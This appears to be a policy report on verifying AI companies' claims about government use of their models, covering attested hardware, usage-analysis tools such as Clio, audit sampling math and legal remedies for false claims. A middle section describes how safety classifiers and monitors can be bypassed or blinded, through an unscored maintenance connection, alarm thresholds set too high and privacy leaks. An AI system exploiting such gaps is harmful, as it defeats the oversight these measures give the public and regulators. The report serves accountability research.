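Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow because the protected area it used had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run large models. Newer GPUs have their own protected mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) tested this mode on NVIDIA's H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), by the vendor Confidential.ai, tested it on the more recent B200.

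A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets anyone confirm mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without seeing the model or trusting the chip maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured several systems that produce these proofs, including zkLLM. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. The computer hashes all the intermediate values in the model's calculation, then reveals only those along one path through the network. This is less secure than a full proof because it depends on an assumption about how distinguishable different models' internal values are.

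| Method | Test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protected area without a GPU (Schnabl and colleagues) | Llama model with 8 billion parameters | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), against $2.61 on a similar unprotected machine and $0.12 on a GPU |
| Protected H100 GPU (Chrapek and Copik) | Large language models | 4–8% less output, with a smaller loss on bigger jobs |
| Protected B200 GPU (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*) | Large language models | 1–3% less output when well configured, 30–40% less with standard settings |
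| Zero-knowledge proof (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*) | Model with 7 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | 33.6 seconds, 341 times as long as the plain calculation |
| Lighter proof (*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*) | Llama model with 7 billion parameters | 5.8 milliseconds to hash the values and 12.44 milliseconds to check; about 3.4 megabytes per proof |

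Schnabl and colleagues' summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio matches their unprotected machine. At their prices, the protected machine cost about 48 times as much as a GPU.

Reported times for generating zero-knowledge proofs vary widely with the hardware and with what each team counts. *Towards Verifiable AI* timed zkLLM at 388 seconds on a model of the same size. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking which model produced an answer, cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a larger model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation. Even the fastest result is far too slow for an agency that sends millions of requests. Protected GPUs add a few per cent of overhead, so overhead is no longer a good reason to refuse attestation.

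### Counting uses without reading them

Attestation can establish what software ran, but the public mostly wants to know what people did with it. AI companies have built tools that report this in general terms. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an early example, which Anthropic uses on conversations with Claude.

Clio has one model read each conversation and answer a set question, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Another program groups similar answers, and a second model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio then discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a last check removes any summary that still contains private information. An analyst sees only the groups and their sizes. In a test on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, Clio sorted the chats by topic with 94% accuracy. It cost $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

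Clio can also find misuse that nobody would notice in a single conversation. It exposed a network of automated accounts that used Claude to write spam for search engines. A similar tool might detect an agency profiling people in bulk, even if each request looked routine.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. According to Anthropic, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions for samples of about 250,000 conversations each, from April and May 2026, and received categories and percentages but never the conversations themselves. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that might help people break its rules, but it could not block an embarrassing finding. This improves on a company's own summary because the outsiders chose the questions.

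Anthropic's tool still can't test a claim about a government customer. The samples excluded business accounts and customers who connect their own software to Claude, and Anthropic promises on its help pages that the tool never analyses a specific customer's behaviour. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) counts linking an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity as a harm that the tool must prevent. That is sensible for a hospital, but the public needs that link when the organisation is an intelligence agency. The rule against reporting on small groups would also hide a unit of six analysts who were profiling protesters.

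An overseer with legal access could run such a tool inside one agency's network without those two rules. The results would help the overseer decide where to look, but would be a poor basis for a verdict. The appendix warns that the tool tends to describe behaviour in the worst light, that it will report a problem in every conversation if asked to find one in each, and that the size of a group should not be treated as a measure of how common a behaviour is. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) used invented medical chats on a local copy of the tool to show that private information can leak despite Clio's layers of protection. *Urania* (2025) describes a successor that has a mathematical privacy guarantee and publishes only keywords that several conversations share.

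Newer monitoring systems look for patterns of misuse as they happen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request and then deleting it isn't enough. Under the new system, the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software searches them for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen passwords and sends alerts to the customer. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reported on 25 November that the system had entered public testing.

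This arrangement protects a bank from a criminal who has stolen an employee's password. If an agency used it and broke its own promise about surveillance, any alert would go to the agency itself, and the software might not check for surveillance at all.

OpenAI announced a different design in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for patterns across requests without the company keeping any of them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive a narrowly defined safety signal. A signal that reaches the provider is more useful for checking a claim, because the customer can't just ignore it. But the provider would know only that the system had flagged something. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes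 that outsiders could not check how the system worked until OpenAI published a promised technical paper.

### How many sessions must someone read?

A complete log of ten million sessions is useful only if someone can find the few that matter. If a forbidden use occurs in a share *r* of sessions, a checker who reads *n* sessions at random misses every case with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, *n* has to be about 3/*r*. If the use occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the checker has to read about 300,000 sessions. If the checker recognises only half the cases they read, the number of sessions doubles.

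| How often the use occurs | Sessions to read if reviewers recognise every case | If they recognise half | Working time for the larger number, at one minute per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 5 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 6 million | 50 years |

The imaginary auditor read 3,000 random sessions, which gives about a 3% chance of meeting a use that occurs once in 100,000.

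Rates this low are realistic. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002% of them, or roughly five, broke the company's election rules. An estimate based on so few cases is rough, because chance alone could produce five when the true average was two or ten. These were also ordinary users, few of whom had reason to hide their activity from Anthropic.

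Classifiers reduce the number of sessions that people must read, but they produce false alarms. Suppose that 100 of ten million sessions break the rule, and that a classifier catches 90% of these violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. That would be good performance for a rule as vague as one on surveillance. The classifier would flag 90 violations and about 100,000 innocent sessions, so about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. The company could truthfully report that its classifier catches 90% of violations, even if its reviewers spent almost all their time on innocent sessions.

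Checking flagged sessions is still much faster than checking a random sample of all sessions. A checker who read about 3,300 flagged sessions at random would have a 95% chance of finding a real case, and this would take some 55 hours instead of 5,000. Running a second classifier on the flagged sessions would help further if the two made unrelated mistakes. At the same error rates, it would leave 81 real cases among about 1,080 flags. But two classifiers trained on similar examples will often make the same mistakes.

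Checking what the classifier missed is much harder. Ten real cases would remain among 9.9 million unflagged sessions, and a reviewer would need to read about 2.6 million of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The missed cases are also unlikely to be a random tenth of the real ones. If the classifier learned from dramatic examples, it will miss routine ones, such as a request to tidy a spreadsheet of names and addresses. The 90% figure comes from test cases that somebody wrote, so its accuracy depends on how well that person understood what surveillance looks like.

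Counting by session may be the wrong approach, because an analyst could build a profile of one protester over 40 sessions without breaking the rule in any of them. A checker could instead group the log by account or by the person described, and then read whole groups, but a log designed to protect privacy may not record those details.

### "Our classifiers ran on every request"

OpenAI has told the public that it will run classifiers on its classified service for the Pentagon. Suppose a company went a little further and announced that its classifiers had run on every request. This claim is a good one to test because it concerns software, not anyone's intentions. The case below is invented.

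Under Zhao's rule, a checkable claim must name four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed to check it and who writes them, and how those records will show whether the claim is true. The announcement names none of these. A usable version would read: "From 1 January to 31 March 2027, version 7 of our surveillance classifier scored every request to our model under this contract before the model answered." This claim would not cover integrators' products under other contracts or any open-weight models.

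A cleared engineer first inspects the approved software package and confirms that the model can't release an answer until the classifier has produced a score and the logger has recorded it. Every few hours during the three months, the examiner's own computer requests signed measurements from each server, and these match the approved package. On 11 February one server restarts and sends no reply for two days, so nobody can tell what it ran in that time.

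Next, the examiner recomputes the hash chain in the classifier's log and compares the latest hash with those an inspector general received each evening. The hashes match, so nobody has altered or removed entries since they were written. The log holds 4,811,950 scores.

The count still needs a second source. The cloud host's gateway, which every request has to pass through, recorded 4,812,306 requests, 356 more than the count. The host's error records show that 340 of the extra requests failed before reaching the model. The other 16 received answers but have no scores because they came through a maintenance connection that bypassed the classifier. Engineers used this connection to test the system.

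The claim is therefore false, but only for 16 of 4.8 million requests. The company could correct it by publishing the exception. One server gave no measurements for two days. The log has scores for that period, but unapproved software could have written them, so the examiner should report that the evidence doesn't settle the question for those days. If the gateway had belonged to the same team as the classifier, the whole count would have been in doubt.

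Suppose the engineers had closed the maintenance connection and the server had never gone silent. The claim would be true, but the Department could still have crossed the red line. A classifier runs on every request even if the company has set its alarm threshold too high to flag anything. If staff can change this threshold after the server starts, the chip's measurements may not cover it. The classifier might also have flagged 48,000 requests that nobody read. Its input would have included a list of names, but not whether they came from a court order or a data broker, or what an analyst did with the answer on another system or with another company's model.

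A company could make the claim more informative by publishing the alarm level, the number of flags, and how many of those a person reviewed. The Department could reasonably object to publishing the level, since a foreign spy with a stolen account could then stay just below it. It would have much less reason to object to publishing the two counts.

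## What does a false claim cost the company that makes it?

An examiner who found 16 unscored requests could prove a company's announcement false, but that alone would probably cost the company nothing. Someone with a right to sue would also have to show that the statement misled customers, investors or the government about something that mattered to them. Regulators have punished companies for several false claims about AI since 2024, but those claims were about what a product could do, not what a customer did with it.

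Suppose an AI company writes on its blog, "No government agency uses our models to monitor Americans," while several of its engineers know that an agency is running the models on location data from commercial brokers. The company sells chatbot subscriptions to the public, has outside investors, and bills the agency. Consumers, investors and the government may each have a legal case against it.

### Four legal routes

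The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, must show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, but it does not have to prove intent. It also treats a factual claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it when it made the claim. The FTC could therefore ask the company what evidence it had at that time, and that evidence would be in the company's own files, not on a classified network.

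But only the FTC can enforce the Act, so it has to want to investigate. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss its commissioners at will, and in a case about the blog post the commission would have to prove in public what another part of the executive branch did. The commission is currently interested in a different kind of AI deception. The policy statement it proposed in July 2026, summarised by Holland & Knight (2026), is about companies that secretly steer their models' answers away from accuracy.

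Securities law bans false statements of material fact in connection with the sale of shares in private or listed companies. Investors who sue must show that the company knew the truth or recklessly ignored it, and that the false statement caused them to lose money. Courts tend to treat ethical commitments as aspirations. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the ethics code the company was promoting, because the code described goals and not facts. A suit over the promise "we will not allow surveillance" might fail for the same reason, but "no agency uses our models for surveillance" is a statement of fact.

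Companies can also hedge by stating a belief. The Intercommunity Peace & Justice Center notes in its Microsoft proposal that the company says it does "not believe" Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses its cloud for mass surveillance. To prove that statement false, an investor would generally have to show that Microsoft either did not hold the belief or hid facts that undercut it.

The SEC has won large sums over specific statements about hazards that later killed people. In 2022 it charged the Brazilian mining company Vale with misleading investors about the safety of its dams, one of which had collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle.

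The False Claims Act punishes anyone who knowingly sends the government a false bill, or a false statement that supports one. The government can recover triple its losses, and an insider can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money. The Act would not cover the blog post, because the agency knows what it does with the models and the company misled only the public. It might apply if the contract required a surveillance classifier and the company billed for one that it had switched off. But the Supreme Court held in 2016 that continued payment after the government learns of a breach is strong evidence that the breach didn't matter to it. The case could therefore fail if the agency never wanted the classifier and kept paying after learning that it was off.

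State consumer laws are the fourth route, and California's produced the closest precedent.

### Kasky v. Nike

In 1996 and 1997 journalists and campaigners reported that workers who made Nike's shoes in Asia were paid less than the law required, beaten and exposed to toxic fumes. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors that its suppliers' workers received lawful wages and were protected from abuse. A leaked audit that Nike had commissioned described dangerous levels of chemicals in a Vietnamese factory.

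Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike in 1998 under California's laws on unfair competition and false advertising. He did not claim to have lost anything, since anyone could then sue on behalf of the public. Nike argued that its letters were part of a debate about globalisation and so had full First Amendment protection. Two courts agreed and dismissed the case.

In May 2002 the California Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by four votes to three. It held that speech is commercial, and therefore subject to ordinary rules against misleading advertising, when a business makes factual claims about its own products or operations to customers or to people likely to influence them. The majority thought Nike was well placed to check facts about how its products were made. The dissenters objected that Nike's critics would not face the same liability for mistakes made in the same debate.

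The US Supreme Court took the case, heard it in April 2003, and dismissed it two months later without a decision. Nike settled that September by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a factory monitoring group to which it already belonged. No court decided whether Nike's statements were true. Nike had also withheld its corporate responsibility report for 2002, citing the lawsuit, so for a while the public had less information about the factories.

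The California ruling against Nike still stands, and a blog post that helps to sell subscriptions fits it fairly well. The AI company could argue that an agency's actions are not part of its own operations, and that it could not check what happened on a classified network. But Nike's statements were also about factories run by independent contractors, and being unable to check a claim is a poor excuse for making it.

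Finding a plaintiff would be harder today. Since 2004, private people have been able to sue under these laws only if they lost money or property because of the false claim. A subscriber who paid because of the blog post might qualify. Washington, D.C. lets some nonprofits sue for the public, and in 2024 its highest court revived an environmental group's case over Coca-Cola's statements about sustainability.

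### What regulators have punished

Regulators call exaggerated claims about AI "AI-washing". The SEC brought its first two cases in March 2024, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, which had advertised AI that they did not use. Together they paid $400,000 without admitting or denying the charges (CFO Brew, 2024). Individuals can also be prosecuted, as Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, was in 2025. Prosecutors accused him of telling investors that AI completed purchases that workers in the Philippines were making by hand. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls his prosecution the first real test of fraud law in this area.

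The FTC has been more active. In January 2026 it resolved a case against Growth Cave (DLA Piper, *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”*, 2026). Its settlement with Air AI, which had used exaggerated earnings claims to sell to small businesses, included an $18 million judgment, but the operators owed only $50,000 because they could not pay the full amount, according to CFO Dive. In August Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer an AI marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026, final orders). That is less than half of one per cent of the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 AI deals.

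A cheaper case, the one against Workado, is the better model for claims about government use. Workado sold a detector of AI-written text that it had trained almost entirely on academic writing. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that under the final order of August 2025, the company may claim accuracy only with competent and reliable evidence, must keep that evidence, and must report to the FTC every year for four years. A similar order would require the blog post's author to keep whatever evidence supported it.

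The FTC has also set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. According to Mondaq, the commission reasoned that almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses. So the FTC probably wouldn't pursue an AI company because an agency misused its model, though it could still pursue the company for a false statement about the misuse.

### A support ticket from an army address

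In February 2026 The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) revealed a confidential complaint that a former Google employee had filed with the SEC in August 2025. In July 2024 someone with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division to help make its Gemini model better at spotting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The person's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli firm that the complaint describes as a military contractor. Google staff suggested fixes and ran internal tests, and the customer later wrote that the problem had resolved itself.

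At the time, Google's published principles ruled out using its AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. The complaint alleges that Google misled investors because it had also included these principles in federal filings.

Google replied that it had answered a general question as it would for any customer, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for any "meaningful" use. The principles contained no spending threshold. The Post found that one Google service tracks objects in video free for the first 1,000 minutes, then charges 15 cents a minute. At that price, a customer could process about 39 hours of footage a month for $200, including the free minutes, though Gemini's prices may differ.

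A company has a better defence under securities law when the sums are small, because an investor might not care about a $200 account. The complaint would also need to show that whoever approved the filings knew about the ticket or recklessly ignored such cases. Recognising a soldier in a video is not necessarily weapons work, and the complaint links the request to operations in Gaza without citing specific evidence.

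The SEC declined to comment. It does not publish complaints and need not investigate them, and it does not appear to have taken public action on this one. Google dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, so the same request today would not contradict them. The ticket is still unusually good evidence because it recorded what the customer wanted in the customer's own words, and an outsider would never have known to ask for the ticket.

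### Who may tell, and whom

The Google complainant used a channel with strong legal protections. Employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress can challenge any retaliation. Someone who reports to the SEC may also receive 10% to 30% of the money the agency collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. SEC rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency.

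Going to the press is much riskier. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised Google's work for Israel after resigning in October 2026, despite a lifetime ban on disparaging the company. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that an executive soon afterwards told British staff that Google would not enforce the ban against former workers who criticise it. Liguori had worked on electricity grids. She posted news articles about the Israeli contract internally, and Google deleted some of them for "aggressive language". Her account is better evidence of how Google treats dissent than of what Israel did with Google's services.

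Courts are still deciding how far protesters count as whistleblowers. A British engineer argues that he blew the whistle by emailing and leafleting colleagues about Google's dropped pledge, but Google DeepMind disputes his account (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). In the United States, a judge has let part of an ex-employee's retaliation suit proceed (*Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests*, Reason, 2026). Protest achieves less than it did in 2018, when a staff revolt made Google give up Project Maven; this year Google signed a Pentagon contract even though more than 600 employees had petitioned against it (Fortune, 2026).

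The engineers in the blog-post example would be in a weaker position than any of these people. Federal law protects defence contractors' employees who report a breach of law connected with a contract, gross waste, or a serious danger to the public. If the agency's monitoring is lawful, the false blog post may not fit any of those categories. The law protects reports to an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain officials, but not to a newspaper. Contractors who work for intelligence agencies come under a separate scheme that the executive branch enforces itself. Employees can also lose their security clearance, and with it their job, and judges rarely review clearance decisions.

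California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes lawful activity of the federal government. An engineer could therefore correct the company's statement only to people who are not allowed to repeat the correction.

### Shareholders

Investors can ask how a company checks its customers without knowing classified facts. In December 2025, a shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on how well it does this won 26.34% of the votes cast in the final count (Microsoft, 2025). Shareholders will vote on a similar proposal on 8 December 2026. Its roughly 56 filers hold more than $300 million in shares, almost four times the previous year's total, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. That is about 0.01% of the company. Even a majority vote would not oblige the board to discuss a particular customer,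 because the proposal is a request and lets Microsoft omit proprietary information.

The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace proposed that Palantir publish an assessment of how its products affect human rights. The proposal won 12.47% of the vote on 3 June 2026, according to *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*, a page in the investor network PRI's database. Three founders control almost half the votes through a special class of shares. Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026) calculated that 56% of the other shareholders' votes were in favour, assuming that every insider voted against. Supporters included Norway's state fund manager and New York City's pension funds.

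Palantir still refuses, saying that its confidentiality agreements prevent such an assessment. The sisters answer that confidentiality may limit what a company publishes but doesn't excuse it from investigating, which is also the position of the UN Guiding Principles. They refiled in October. Investors have filed another proposal, listed in PRI's *Customer Use of Products Contributing to Human Rights Harms at Palantir Technologies*, asking for an outside report on how Palantir determines whether customers' use of its defence products contributes to harm.

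These votes may soon end, because on 16 September the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, which makes listed companies include qualifying shareholders' proposals in the voting papers they send to all shareholders. It argues that the rule exceeds the SEC's authority and that state law should decide the matter. SEC staff had already stopped telling companies whether they may leave a proposal out, according to Keel, May and colleagues (2026) in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*.

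The SEC would also abolish the notices on its website in which investors explain their case to other shareholders. Investor Advocates used one in October to criticise Microsoft's June summary. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). But Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found considerably less support for environmental and social proposals this year.

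### What it costs to insist

A company risks more by enforcing its limits than by misdescribing them. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for keeping two of its restrictions. A customer can also leave. According to The Washington Post, a Google employee warned colleagues that Israel's defence ministry might turn to Amazon if Google did not approve its requests for more AI capacity.

A supplier's only remedy is usually to end the contract, and then the agency hires a competitor and nobody outside learns why. Under Israel's cloud contract, Google and Amazon could not do even that. Suppliers could negotiate smaller remedies, such as a right to suspend one unit's account, as Microsoft did, or to publish the fact that an agency had refused to answer a question. But no single supplier has much incentive to ask for these while its rivals will sign without them. The easiest course is to keep public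 promises vague, or to withdraw them as Google did.

### When the evidence comes out

| Route | Who can start it | When the company must produce evidence | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | The FTC | During the investigation, before any case | In a complaint or settlement, mostly as summary |
| State consumer law, public case | A state's attorney general | Before any case, by subpoena | From the complaint onwards |
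| State consumer law, private case | A customer who lost money; in Washington, D.C., some nonprofits | In discovery, which can begin soon after filing in state court | When either side attaches it to a motion |
| Securities fraud, private case | Investors who lost money | Only after a judge refuses to dismiss | When either side attaches it to a motion |
| False Claims Act | The government, or an insider on its behalf | During a secret investigation | After the court unseals the case |
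| Shareholder's demand for company records | A shareholder with credible grounds for suspicion | Before any case | Often never, because the company can require confidentiality |

In securities cases, Congress has delayed discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Plaintiffs must therefore plead detailed facts about what executives knew before they can use discovery to get internal documents. Shareholders can demand company records much earlier, but since 2025 Delaware, where many large companies incorporate, has mostly limited these demands to board papers, which would seldom include support tickets.

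A state attorney general has the best chance of holding a company to account for a false claim. California's attorney general does not answer to the president and can require a company that advertises in the state to produce the facts behind its claims, which private plaintiffs cannot do. Sales notes, support tickets, drafts of the blog post and emails from worried engineers would show whether the company had any basis for its statement, without the attorney general having to establish what the agency did. Many of these records would be unclassified.

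A case that tried to prove the surveillance itself would probably fail. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit threw out a suit by five men who accused Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, of planning the CIA flights that took them to be tortured. The government had intervened, and the judges accepted by six votes to five that hearing the case would risk exposing state secrets.

Two earlier lawsuits suggest how long sworn evidence takes to come out. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019, and the testimony of NSO's staff became public about five years later, as the judge prepared to rule on liability. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced sworn statements about who can see and switch off Claude within weeks, because Anthropic asked for an emergency injunction and both sides had to support their arguments at once. An attorney general who asked a court to order the blog post taken down could create similar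 pressure. Judges are wary of restraining speech before a trial, but the company would still have to give its reasons for the claim in a sworn declaration or withdraw the claim.
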